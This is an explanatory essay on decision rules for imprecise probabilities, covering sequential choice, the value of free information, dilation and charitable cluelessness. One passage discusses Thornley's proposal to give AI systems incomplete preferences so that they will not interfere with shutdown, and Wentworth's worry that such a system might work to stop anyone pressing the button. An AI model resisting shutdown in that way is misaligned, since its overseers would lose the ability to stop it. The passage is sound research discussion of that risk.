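Others deny the fourth premise or weaken it. Levi accepted that an agent who follows E-admissibility may refuse both bets. He thought she need not use the same probability in two different decisions, and that requiring her to do so would make her judgements too rigid over time. Seidenfeld was sure that someone who, at certain odds, would bet neither on an event nor against it may be rational, though he had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as such a person.

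Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong. They think it is enough that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and she can, since she may accept one bet or both. Her rule also permits her to refuse both, but they don't consider this an objection because the rule never requires her to.

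The reply is adequate for anyone who regards maximality as only a necessary condition on rational choice. But most people who understood the arrangement would think it a mistake to refuse both bets. Exact probabilities explain why, whereas the maximality rule, applied to one choice at a time, does not.

On Moss's account, an agent with a set of probability functions acts by identifying with one of them, and she may later identify with a different one. According to Mahtani, Moss thinks that refusing both bets is not irrational if the agent genuinely changes her mind in between, which typically takes time and some psychological effort. Elga's case rules this out, because the second bet follows immediately and the weather is hardly worth the effort.

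Suppose the graduate leaves Law+ for the conservatory because she has decided that music matters most, spends two years there, comes to care more about a secure income, and takes the ordinary legal post. She has ended up with less than she had, but it would be harsh to call her irrational. If she makes the same swaps between Monday and Tuesday, without changing her mind about what matters, she has been careless. The jobs, their scores and the order of the swaps are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on these cannot distinguish them.

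### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen makes the idea of choosing between plans precise with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each decision, the agent identifies the plans still open to her that strong maximality permits. She may choose any of these that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. Strong maximality is Richard Bradley's version of the maximality rule, and it agrees with the ordinary version for any agent with a representor.

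On Tuesday, the graduate can keep Conservatory or swap it for Law, and neither option is better than the other. But on Monday, the plan that ends in Law was worse than keeping Law+, so the rule requires her to keep Conservatory. In Elga's case, an agent who has refused A must accept B, because refusing both was worse from the start than accepting both. An agent who has accepted A may accept or refuse B. The backward-looking part of the rule only decides between plans that the agent's preferences leave open, so it never makes her act against a preference.

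Petersen proves results for three kinds of planner. A naive planner picks her favourite plan at each point and reconsiders at the next. When outcomes are certain, any plan she accepts now remains acceptable as she carries it out, and any plan she later finds acceptable was also acceptable at the beginning. So she always ends with an outcome that no other available outcome beats. The result extends to chance events if their probabilities do not depend on what she plans to do afterwards.

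A sophisticated planner works backwards from the last decision and considers only plans she would carry out. Strong maximality keeps her from making a sequence of choices that leaves her worse off only if it includes the backward-looking part. It then protects her even when the probabilities depend on her later plans, as when a predictor has already responded to what she is going to do. A resolute planner keeps to the plan she chose at the outset, so she hardly faces this problem.

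These theorems counter the claim that incomplete preferences inevitably lead to losses, but they do not resolve Sally's case, because the rule treats bet B differently depending on whether she has refused A. Petersen's agent violates the second premise by design. Whether that is acceptable depends on the earlier point that something has to break the deadlock.

### How far past choices narrow later ones

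If an agent's past choices can rule out options, they might eventually rule out so many that she behaves as if she had a complete ranking. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern, and treats it differently depending on how much the agent knows about the decisions ahead.

Suppose first that she knows them all, or has a probability for each way they might go. Petersen and Eric Chen argue that no worrying narrowing then occurs. Imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that stands between a bale of hay and a bucket of water, each five metres away, and cannot compare them. Once it starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will stop. But its preferences have not changed, because it is only carrying out a choice that could have gone the other way. Likewise, the graduate's obligation to stay at the conservatory on Tuesday was part of what she chose on Monday.

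Petersen proves that if an unexpected decision only rearranges options that she already knew about, her choice remains as open as before. If it brings new options, her earlier choices can restrict her. Suppose she thought that Law+ and Conservatory were the only jobs on offer, and took Conservatory. Then she is offered Law. She has no preference between Law and Conservatory, and could have taken either if she had faced that choice first. But because she has passed up Law+, the extended rule forbids Law.

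It cannot protect her from every loss. She might take Law without asking the conservatory for an interview, and learn too late that the interview would also have led to an offer of Law+. An agent with complete preferences and the same information could make the same mistake, so Petersen does not treat it as an objection to incomplete preferences.

When preferences are transitive, this narrowing has a limit. However many decisions the agent makes, options always remain open to her if she cannot compare them with each other and nothing she has met or will meet is better than any of them. Petersen makes the limit easy to calculate by assuming that the options can be sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class and no two from different classes. She can then always choose between at least as many options as there are classes, because the best option in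 each class can never be forbidden.

The graduate's jobs happen to fit this pattern. Law and Law+ form one class, Conservatory and Administration form another, and Teaching is alone in a third. Her past choices may rule out Law or Administration, but she can always choose between Law+, Conservatory and Teaching.

However, the assumption can easily fail. The academy's well-paid job with some music in it, at (10.5, 5.5), beats both Law and Teaching, but she can't compare Law with Teaching, so the classes no longer exist. If she had once turned down the academy for the conservatory, the rule would no longer let her choose Law or Teaching. Turning down a few very good offers could therefore rule out many of her other options, though she would always have at least one left.

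### Do such agents complete their own preferences?

The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. They model the agent as a committee that moves from one state to another only if no member vetoes the move. In their example, two people sharing a pizza both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about where anchovy ranks, so one vetoes the move from mushroom to anchovy and the other vetoes the move from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gives up a veto with a suitably chosen probability, they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

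The graduate can gain in the same way. Suppose she is equally likely to start in Law or in Conservatory, and has one chance to move, from Law to Conservatory or from Conservatory to Law+. If she moves only when the move is better according to both functions, she stays where she is, and her expected utilities are 6.5 and 5.5. If she commits beforehand to accepting either move, she is equally likely to end up in Conservatory or Law+, and her expected utilities are 6.75 and 5.75. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to bind or modify themselves until their preferences are complete, since otherwise they would miss gains of this kind.

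The main objection is that the veto rule causes the loss, not the incompleteness. An agent who follows the rule treats whatever she now has as the default, as in Bewley's inertia, and looks only one step ahead. A graduate who applies the maximality rule to whole plans will not refuse both moves, because accepting both is better. She may accept both, always end up at the conservatory (3, 9), or always end up in a legal job (10.25, 2.25). She avoids the loss even though she does not rank these three plans.

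Wentworth replies to Petersen that such an agent chooses a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the narrowing has happened all at once. This matters for the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to give AI systems incomplete preferences so that they will not interfere with their own shutdown. Wentworth fears that if a system picked a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it might then work to keep anyone from pressing it. Petersen agrees that Dynamic Strong Maximality would not prevent this by itself, and relies on the further conditions in Thornley's proposal.

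Wentworth's point is fair as a description of a single run through a known set of decisions, because some complete ranking will fit whatever the agent does. But it fails as a prediction of what the agent would do if it started again. Suppose the graduate chooses Conservatory over Law+ but could have chosen otherwise. We can't account for this by modelling her as indifferent, because an indifferent person would choose the conservatory if it offered a small raise, and she might still choose Law+ the next time.

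## Free information that widens the set of verdicts

An agent who can gather information before deciding also faces a sequence of choices, first whether to look and then what to do. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent with one probability function and one utility function. An agent with a set of functions has no such guarantee, and the maximality rule can permit her to pay to remain ignorant.

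### Good's theorem

Suppose again that the graduate has only u₁, puts her chance of passing the law firm's exam at 0.8, and is choosing between the firm's offer and Teaching. The firm's offer is worth 8.4 and Teaching 5, so she accepts the offer. If the firm let her sit the exam before she replied, she would take Law if she passed and Teaching if she failed. Her expected utility would then be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.

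The proof compares two orders of adding and choosing. Suppose the information will arrive as exactly one of several messages. For each option a and message e, let f(a, e) be the probability of e multiplied by the expected utility of a given e. Without looking, the agent must take the same option whatever the message would have been, so the most she can expect is

max over a of Σₑ f(a, e).

If she looks, she can take the best option for each message, so she can expect

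Σₑ max over a of f(a, e).

Let a* be the best option without looking. She can still take a* after any message, so the best option for each message scores at least as high as a*, and the second sum is at least as large as the first. In the exam case, f for the offer is 8 on a pass and 0.4 on a fail, and f for Teaching is 4 on a pass and 1 on a fail. The offer has the larger total, 8.4, while taking the larger entry for each message gives 8 + 1 = 9.

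*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three conditions for the theorem: the states must be independent of what the agent does, her choices must be consistent over time, and her probabilities must be countably additive (which matters only with infinitely many possibilities). The theorem can therefore fail in games, where other players may respond to what someone has learned.

"Free" also means that the knowledge leaves the value of every outcome unchanged. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives the example of someone who offers to name the murderer before you decide whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express*. That information costs no money, but it spoils the book. The theorem concerns only expectations, so a particular result can still be bad news. If the graduate fails the exam, her expected utility drops from 8.4 to 5.

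### White's coin

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White described a case in which an observation seems to make you lose an opinion. A friend has a coin that you know is fair. He knows whether some proposition X is true, but you have no idea. He writes whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the other on the tails side, then paints the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He tosses it, and you see it land with "X" facing up.

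Let H be the proposition that the coin landed heads, and Y the proposition that the "X" side is up. Y is true exactly when H and X are both true or both false. Every function in your set gives H a probability of 1/2, but the probability x that they give X ranges over the whole interval from 0 to 1. Since the toss is independent of X, the probability of Y is x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2, and the probability that H and Y are both true is x/2. If you learn Y, the probability of H becomes x. If you learn that Y is false, it becomes 1 − x. Either way, your probability for H spreads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, which statisticians call dilation.

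White thinks the case shows that sets of probabilities are a bad model of rational belief. You know nothing about X, so seeing "X" seems irrelevant to whether a fair coin landed heads. The case also appears to violate van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires your present opinion to match the opinion you expect to have later. You know that your probability for H will soon be the whole interval, so the principle requires it to be the whole interval already, even though the coin is fair.

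The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the first complaint by noting that Y is irrelevant to H only if X has a probability of exactly 1/2. Someone nearly sure of X would rightly take the "X" side as strong evidence of heads, and someone nearly sure that X was false would rightly take it as evidence of tails. If you have no opinion about X, you don't know which way the evidence points. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum add that learning an "if and only if" statement has unintuitive effects even for people with exact probabilities, so the oddity may not come from the sets.

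The encyclopedia's answer to the second complaint, which draws on the philosopher James Joyce among others, is that an interval for H describes your beliefs incompletely. The functions that gave X a high probability give H a high probability if you learn Y, and a low one if you learn that Y is false. The two resulting sets of functions therefore differ, although they assign H the same interval. Each function also satisfies Reflection by itself, because the average of x and 1 − x is 1/2.

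Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, agrees that the mistake is to require your interval for H to match the later one. Molinari proposes two weaker principles of deference, Strong and Weak Total Trust, and shows that agents with sets of probabilities always defer to their better-informed selves in these senses.

These replies seem to me an adequate defence of the beliefs. They help less with decisions, because whether the maximality rule requires a simple bet on H depends only on the range of probabilities for H, and that range is the same after either message.

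### A bet on the coin

Suppose your utility is linear in money and you can take a bet on White's coin that wins £10 if it landed heads and loses £8 if tails. If you don't look, the bet is worth £1 under every function, so the maximality rule requires you to take it. If you look, the bet is worth 18x − 8 pounds after you see "X" and 10 − 18x pounds after you see "not X". Both values range from −8 to 10, so after either message the rule permits both betting and refusing.

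Here is what each plan is worth in pounds, before the toss, under three of your functions:

| Plan | x = 0.1 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet without looking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Look, then bet anyway | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Look, bet only on seeing "X" | −3.1 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Look, bet only on seeing "not X" | 4.1 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Look, then refuse either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Good's theorem holds in each column, since some plan that involves looking is worth at least £1. Under every function, looking and then betting anyway is worth £1 more than looking and then refusing either way. Yet the maximality rule, applied after you look, permits you to refuse whichever side you see.

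If you foresee that you would refuse the bet whichever message you get, looking is worth nothing to you and betting without looking is worth £1. You should then pay any amount less than £1 to avoid the message. Worst-case choice guarantees this result, because the bet's lowest expected value after either message is −£8, so you know in advance that you would have to refuse it.

The loss can be much larger than £1. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern consider someone who must guess whether an event has occurred, knowing its probability but not how it relates to a signal. Suppose 1 percent of people have a condition, and a patient takes a test whose connection with the condition is completely unknown. Someone who ignores the test and guesses that the patient is healthy is right 99 percent of the time. Someone who uses the result and follows the worst-case rule guesses at random,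 and is right half the time.

### Permitted to pay, never required

The maximality rule doesn't determine what you would do after looking, so it is harder to say what looking is worth. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discussed a similar decision in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), and Bradley and Steele later examined how much of Good's result still holds.

They first reject the argument that Good's theorem shows you should look. If we think of your set as a committee in which each function is one member's opinion, the theorem implies that every member thinks looking is at least as good as not looking. But each member thinks so on the assumption that he or she will make the later decision, and the members would use the information in incompatible ways. The member who is certain of X values looking at £5, provided that the committee bets only on seeing "X". The member who is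 certain that X is false also values it at £5, provided that the committee does the opposite.

Bradley and Steele therefore give looking several values under each function, one for each combination of choices that the rule might permit later. When x is 0.9, looking could be worth £4.10, £1, nothing or −£3.10. On their account, one action beats another only if its lowest value is higher than the other's highest under every function.

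On this version of maximality, not looking never beats looking, whether or not there is a fee for not looking. Take any function in the set. After each message, the option that is best under that function is maximal, because no other option is better under every function in the set. The possible values of looking therefore include the value of following that function throughout, which by Good's theorem is at least as high as the value of not looking. So the rule always permits looking. The same argument works for E-admissibility.

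But the rule also permits you to pay to avoid the message. Bradley and Steele accept this, and replace the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational with a weaker one, that a rule should never require an agent to avoid free evidence. Maximality satisfies the weaker principle, but worst-case choice violates it.

They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better, because a rule that keeps a complete ranking has to give up independence, which also leads to information avoidance. The graduate's earlier choice shows how this can happen even without dilation. She names Law or Teaching, and her answer counts only if a coin lands tails. Under worst-case choice she names Law before the toss, and her lowest expected utility is 5.5. If she sees the coin first, she will choose Teaching on tails, which lowers it to 4. She would therefore give up as much as 1.5 units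 of utility to answer before seeing the coin.

### How much she may pay

Bradley and Steele accept that it can be permissible to pay to avoid free information, and their version of the rule permits fees larger than the value of the bet. With the bet on White's coin, which is worth £1, it permits any fee up to £5. For the member who is certain of X, looking could be worth as little as −£4, because the committee might then bet only on seeing "not X". Someone who paid £3 to avoid the message and then took the bet would expect to lose £2 under every function, whereas looking and refusing the bet would have cost nothing. In Bradley and Steele's own example, the bet is worth 1 and the rule permits a fee of up to 1.5.

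Molinari sketches a version that treats looking as choosing the pair {bet, refuse} and not looking as choosing the bet alone. This version excludes one set of options only if every option in it is worse than some option in the other set, and every option in the other set is better than some option in it. For White's coin, this permits fees of up to £1. The two versions therefore differ by £4 on the same decision, and neither follows from the rule for a single menu.

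According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), rules that permit several options, such as maximality and E-admissibility, don't give information a single value until we add a convention for choosing among the options or reporting the results. Here the message could be worth anything from −£5 to £4 compared with betting at once.

The result that the maximality rule never requires you to avoid information also depends on treating your later choice as completely open. Suppose you know that you always toss a second coin when the rule permits two options. You would then bet half the time after either message, so looking would be worth 50p under every function. Not looking would be better under every function even if it carried a 40p fee, so the rule would require you to pay the fee and not look. It would be strange if you were permitted to look only because you couldn't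 predict your own later choice.

A better response is to apply the rule to whole plans, as the previous section did with Elga's bets. For every plan to choose without looking, there is a plan to look and then choose the same option anyway. Apart from the fee, the two plans have the same expected utility under every function, so looking is better than paying not to look. When applied to plans, the maximality rule therefore never permits paying to avoid free information. In White's case it also rules out looking and then refusing regardless of what you see.

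Bradley and Steele deliberately evaluate present actions instead of plans. They compare the agent with Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows the sirens' song will make him jump overboard. The comparison suits worst-case choice, which will require you to refuse the bet once you have looked. It doesn't suit maximality, because after either message you have no preference against betting and so can carry out the plan.

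Keeping to a plan is harder to check here than in Elga's case. There, an agent who remembers refusing the first bet knows that she must accept the second, but here you see only one side of the coin. If you see "X" and refuse, your refusal fits the permitted plan of betting only on seeing "not X", and nothing you do afterwards can show whether you would have bet on seeing "not X". Keeping to a plan therefore requires deciding beforehand how you will respond to each message.

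We could also try to prevent dilation by changing how people update their sets or by ruling out the sets that dilate. Bradley and Steele examine both strategies in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, and they say in their 2016 paper that dilation is not a good reason to abandon the usual method of updating each function separately. But a set can dilate without changing any verdict. If your probability for X ran only from 0.45 to 0.55, either message would spread your probability for H over the same range, and the bet would still be worth at least 10p under every function. The rule would then require you to bet whether or not you had looked. Your choices become unsettled only when the range for X extends below 4/9 or above 5/9.

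## How wide the set should be and how much the rule then forbids

With White's coin, whether the maximality rule required the bet depended on how wide the range for X was. Width matters in the same way in every decision, because a preference is unanimous only if every function in the set ranks one option above the other. Enlarging the set can therefore remove unanimous preferences but never add any.

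Adding one function to the set may be enough to make every option permissible. Suppose the graduate starts to care about free evenings and adds a third function, which gives Law 0, Conservatory 4, Teaching 3 and Administration 5. Until then, her only preference among the four offers was for Conservatory over Administration. The new function ranks Administration higher, so she may now take any of the four.

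For beliefs, the widest set contains every probability function. For each state of the world, some function in the set is certain of that state, so one gamble beats another only if it pays more in every state. Someone with this set may turn down a ticket that pays £1,000 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads and costs a penny if it lands tails. If her lowest probability for heads were even one in 50,000, the rule would require her to take the ticket.

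### Options that are almost dominated

Seamus Bradley finds the rule too permissive because it allows options that are "almost dominated". The earlier bets paid £1 for one head or £1 for ten heads in a row. If the ten-toss bet also pays a small sum s whatever happens, the single-toss bet is worth p − p¹⁰ − s pounds more, where p is the chance of heads. At p = 0 it is worth s less, so the rule lets someone whose range for p runs from 0 to 1 choose the ten-toss bet, however small s is.

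As p increases, p − p¹⁰ rises and then falls, so its lowest value over any range is at one of the two ends. Here is how far the single-toss bet leads at each end, before we subtract s:

| Range for heads | Lead at the lower end | Lead at the upper end | The rule forbids the ten-toss bet if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | (never) |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 1p | 8.6p | 1p |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 5p | 35p | 5p |
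| 0.2 to 0.8 | 20p | 69p | 20p |

So the objection is partly about how wide the set is. Someone who seriously allows for a coin that lands heads less than one time in twenty has a reason to want the sure 5p, because with such a coin the ten-toss bet is the better one. She should not have those probabilities in her set unless she seriously allows for such a coin. Bradley himself says that when imprecision is moderate, ruling out beaten options will often settle the choice.

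### What the members are

How wide the set should be depends on what it means for a function to belong to it, and there are at least four views about what membership means.

We can picture each function in the set as the opinion of a member of an imaginary committee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this committee picture to Joyce, who credits Elga. The committee includes every opinion that the evidence does not rule out, so the set is widest where the agent knows least.

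Levi's sets represent the agent's unresolved conflicts. A function belongs in the set only if she recognises it as a permissible basis for her choice, as the graduate does with u₁ and u₂. She need not include a function just because she can't refute it, so this reading tends to produce smaller sets.

Walley thought that most sets describe an agent incompletely. On this view a function belongs in the set if it fits what we have learned about her so far, and the set shrinks as we ask more questions. If the rule permits two options, that may only mean that we haven't yet asked her to compare them.

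The last reading appeals to vagueness. Mahtani mentions the philosopher Susanna Rinard's version, on which whatever holds across the set is determinately true of the agent. A function belongs to the set if it is one acceptable way of making her attitudes precise. This reading fits E-admissibility better than maximality, because no acceptable way of making the graduate's values precise makes Teaching the best job, so Teaching is determinately not best.

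These readings leave open which functions the evidence excludes. White formulated but did not endorse the "chance grounding thesis", according to which your probabilities should cover every chance that your evidence leaves open. In Joyce's counterexample, someone draws a coin from an urn that contains, for every coin biased towards heads, another equally biased towards tails. The coin's chance of landing heads could have many values, but your probability for heads should be exactly 1/2. Joyce proposes the weaker demand that your probabilities cover the whole range of chances if that range is all you know.

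Even this has an awkward consequence. Mahtani describes a coin of wholly unknown bias that you will toss 25 times. Your probability for heads on the last toss starts as the whole range from 0 to 1. Suppose the first 24 tosses all land heads. However low a probability is, some function in your set now assigns it to heads on the last toss, because that function started out even lower. Your range is therefore unchanged, and the maximality rule still permits you to bet on tails at even odds.

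A set slightly smaller than the full range from 0 to 1 can narrow quickly with evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90 or 10 percent of the time, and your probability that it favours heads runs from 0.05 to 0.95. Three heads in a row multiply the odds that it favours heads by 9³ = 729, so your range becomes roughly 0.975 to 0.9999. The same three heads would leave the full range unchanged.

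In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard rejects the full range partly because it prevents learning of this kind. Rinard also argues that if you know every marble in one urn is green, and know nothing about the marbles in another, you should be more confident of drawing green from the first. But if your range for the second urn includes 1, one of your functions gives both draws the same probability.

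So there is a good case against the widest sets that doesn't depend on any theory of choice, but it doesn't settle how wide a set should be. Philosophers who permit imprecise probabilities without ever requiring them leave that to the agent. On their view, as Mahtani explains, someone who knows only that a chance lies between 0.2 and 0.8 must keep their probabilities within that range but need not include all of it. How much the rule permits then depends largely on the agent's choice of set.

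### Two charities

The width of the set has practical consequences when people try to do as much good as they can. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved a young child's life for about $4,500 on average. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, at about $7,500 a wish. Effective altruists, who try to give where their money helps most, think that the choice is easy. Mogensen argues that it isn't, on these grounds:

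1. A donor who cares only about doing good, and counts everyone equally, must consider all the consequences of a gift.
2. On any reasonable probability function, nearly all the difference in expected value between two gifts comes from their possible effects over centuries or longer.
3. The evidence about those effects is too incomplete and mixed to support one probability function, so a rational donor has a set of them.
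4. This set is wide enough to include a function on which giving to Make-A-Wish does more good.
5. A donor should prefer one gift to another only if it does more good on every function in the set.

It follows that the donor need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. She need not prefer Make-A-Wish either.

To show why remote consequences count, Mogensen retells a priest's story about a colleague, Johann Kühberger, who as a boy is said to have saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. We could ignore most such effects if we steeply discounted later harms just because they are later, but few philosophers think that reasonable. Some have suggested that the unknown effects of any two acts will roughly cancel out. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, sets out the challenge by noting that this is unlikely, and that the unknown consequences will probably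 matter more than those we can assess.

The claim that long-run effects dominate rests on the size of the future. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a change in the risk of one in ten thousand trillion is worth one life. If a donor's gift saves a child but also, on one of her functions, raises the risk of extinction by slightly more than that, the gift does net harm on that function.

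The evidence for the third step is easier to examine. Saving children may increase a population, or reduce it, because parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Studies disagree about which effect is larger. A larger population puts more strain on the environment but also produces more inventions, and some philosophers hold that extra lives worth living are good in themselves. A donor would have to settle these questions and then work out how the answers affect the next few thousand years.

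Mogensen acknowledges having no proof that the set must be wide enough for the fourth step. There is no accepted theory of how imprecise probabilities should respond to evidence, and people may not always be in a position to know what their evidence is. Mogensen relies on intuition instead, and thinks it is strong enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees.

This is reasonable, because the function need not be extreme. With Bradley's coin, the probabilities that kept the ten-toss bet permissible were close to 0 or 1, and there were independent reasons to drop them. Here the function's estimate of extinction risk only has to differ from its neighbours' by a tiny amount, and no study of bed nets could detect an effect of that size.

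Mogensen claims only that we can't rule out the maximality rule, since its rivals have faults too. E-admissibility gives the same result when there are only two charities to choose from, but it might not when there are more. If one function ranks Make-A-Wish above bed nets because it counts bed nets as causing harmful population growth, it would probably rank a gift to family planning higher still. If every function ranks some option above Make-A-Wish, E-admissibility forbids Make-A-Wish. Maximality still permits it as long as no single option ranks above it on every function. But Mogensen doubts that we know of any family planning project whose own side effects are safe enough for the comparison.

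### Accepting the verdict

The simplest reply is to accept that impartial concern for good consequences does not settle the choice. When the rule permits a gift, that only means no other gift is better on every function, and a donor may have other reasons for choosing the bed nets. She might think she owes more to children she can foreseeably save than to people who might exist in a thousand years.

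If she brings in such reasons only when the long run leaves a choice open, her preferences can run in a circle. Suppose she has two functions for the total good that each of three gifts does, and breaks deadlocks by the number of lives saved this year:

| Gift | Total good on function 1 | Total good on function 2 | Lives saved this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Clinic | 3 | −2 | 2 |
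| Seeds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Seeds does more good than Nets on both functions, so she prefers Seeds to Nets. The functions disagree about Nets and Clinic, so she uses the tie-breaker and prefers Nets, which saves more lives this year. They also disagree about Clinic and Seeds, and the tie-breaker favors Clinic. When all three gifts are available, the rule excludes Nets and the tie-breaker selects Clinic. Without Seeds, she switches from Clinic to Nets. Her choices with the tie-breaker therefore violate alpha, which maximality alone satisfies.

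Accepting the verdict also commits her to a view about more than charities. Nearly every act has effects that spread for centuries, and Kühberger's rescue was an ordinary good deed. If the argument works for bed nets, it probably works for rescuing a drowning child. Those who accept it have to say that impartial concern for good consequences gives almost no guidance about anything, and that the reason to rescue the child lies elsewhere. Mogensen does not go that far, and is inclined to believe the usual conclusions of effective altruists. Mogensen's difficulty is finding a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are.

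### Rejecting the rule and keeping the set

*What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes resisting by rejecting imprecise probabilities from resisting by accepting them and rejecting maximality. The second is attractive because the rule lets a single function block a preference that all the others support. If a doctor's functions give estimates of a drug's effect that run from one minute of life lost to forty years gained, maximality permits the doctor to withhold it.

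Some participants in recent forum debates therefore want verdicts to come in degrees. One idea is to score an option by dividing the midpoint of its range of expected values by half the width of the range. The drug then scores very nearly 1, the score of an option that is better than doing nothing on every function. Suppose a gift is certain to save one life and has later effects worth anywhere from −h to h lives. Its total value runs from 1 − h to 1 + h, so it scores 1/h when h is more than 1. Maximality requires the gift only if h is below 1, whereas the score falls gradually as h rises above 1.

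We get an answer about the charities from the score only because we assumed that the good and bad later effects were equally large. If the loss in the worst case were slightly larger than the gain in the best case, the score could be negative, and we can't tell from our evidence which is larger.

Ranking options by the midpoints of their ranges also has a structural problem, because adding the same unrelated prospect to two options can reverse their order. Suppose three functions value an irrigation scheme at 4, 0 and 0, and a school at 1, 1 and 1. The midpoints are 2 and 1, so the scheme is ahead. Now add to both a prospect worth 0, −10 and 10 on the three functions. The scheme's values become 4, −10 and 10, with a midpoint of 0, and the school's become 1, −9 and 11, with a midpoint of 1. The school is now ahead, although the difference in value between the two projects is unchanged on every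 function.

We can avoid this by taking the midpoint of the difference between the two options, since whatever they share then cancels out. But this method can rank options in a circle. Suppose option x is (1, 1, −4), option y is (−2, 3, −2), and doing nothing is (0, 0, 0). The advantage of x over y is (3, −2, −2), and that of y over doing nothing is (−2, 3, −2), so both have a midpoint of 0.5. Yet the advantage of doing nothing over x is (−1, −1, 4), with a midpoint of 1.5. The method therefore ranks x above y, y above doing nothing, and doing nothing above x.

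The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok explains why it is hard to do better. Any preferences that satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity are the shared preferences of some set of utility functions. If an agent adds preferences to those her set supports and still satisfies the axioms, her expanded preferences come from a smaller set, drawn from the old functions and their averages. So the doctor can prefer the drug only if we break an axiom or drop the functions on which the drug does harm.

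Defenders of maximality on the forum reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that the set contains several functions only because the evidence does not rank any of them above the others, and that a function less plausible than another should have been left out. They also argue that the evidence provides no way of counting functions, so it is meaningless to say that nearly all of them favour the drug. On this view, when the functions disagree about two options, the maximality rule implies only that the evidence favours neither.

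This argument is strong once the set is fixed, so the dispute should be about which functions belong in the set. The argument applies only to comparisons between two options, so it doesn't help us choose between maximality and E-admissibility on larger menus. It also assumes that plausibility is all or nothing, which some theories deny. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, for example, gave each function an index of reliability.

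Averaging the functions by such an index would bring back a single function. It is better to use the index to form a series of nested sets, with only the most reliable functions in the smallest. The four ranges in the coin table could be such a series. With a sure sum of 3p, the preference for the single-toss bet holds on the ranges 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.05 to 0.95, but not on the two wider ones. We can then say how robust a preference is without violating transitivity or independence, since the preferences given by each set satisfy both. But the agent still has to decide how robust a preference must be before she acts on it.

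### Returning to one function

In a comment thread titled *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, one participant considers a forecaster who puts the probability of an event between 10 and 40 percent. The participant has no view about when each end of the range applies, and so would weigh them equally and use 25 percent. The reply was that this is an objection to imprecise probabilities, not to maximality. A forum post, *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions*, takes the same position about bed nets, holding that one probability function over the total well-being in the history of the universe is enough.

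People who take this view need another account of the difference between knowing a lot and knowing little. Lewis describes cluelessness as fragility, meaning that the donor has a probability but it would shift easily. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, if you have seen a coin tossed a hundred times and about half the tosses were heads, one more toss hardly changes your probability for heads. If you have never seen the coin tossed, one toss can change it a lot, even though you started from 1/2 in both cases. Many people prefer to bet on the familiar coin, but the encyclopedia adds that this difference does not justify the preference.

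A single function has clear advantages. Carr (2020) notes that we have well-understood theories of how exact degrees of belief should fit together, respond to evidence and guide preferences. An agent with one function also avoids the losses from sequences of choices and from free information described in the last two sections.

It is hard to say which function she should have. The encyclopedia reports Chandler's argument that no single function can represent having no opinion about a quantity. Suppose you know only that a car takes between one and two minutes to cover a mile. If you spread your probability evenly over the possible times, the chance that it takes less than a minute and a half is 1/2. But the car's speed is between half a mile and one mile a minute, and it takes less than a minute and a half if it travels faster than two thirds of a mile a minute. If you spread your probability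 evenly over the possible speeds, the same ignorance gives the same event a chance of 2/3.

Choosing a single utility function would settle the donor's decision between the two charities, but it would not make her any better informed. Her choice of function would depend on whether she thinks bed nets slightly raise or slightly lower the risk of extinction, and the next article she reads about population could reverse her verdict.

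### Where to draw the line

A donor who uses a set of functions has to draw its boundary somewhere, and any exact boundary looks arbitrary. If 0.75 is too exact a probability for a claim about the climate in 2080, because 0.7497 would do as well, then a range from 0.05 to 0.95 has two endpoints that are too exact. A set of sets would also have exact boundaries. Mogensen mentions Aidan Lyon's suggestion of a fuzzy set, to which functions belong to varying degrees. This avoids a sharp boundary only until the agent has to decide, because she must then settle what degree of membership is enough.

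According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a set of functions represents differences in belief that one function misses, and we should add further levels only when we need them. Similarly, we can ignore the moon's gravity when calculating the path of a cannonball, but not when predicting the tides.

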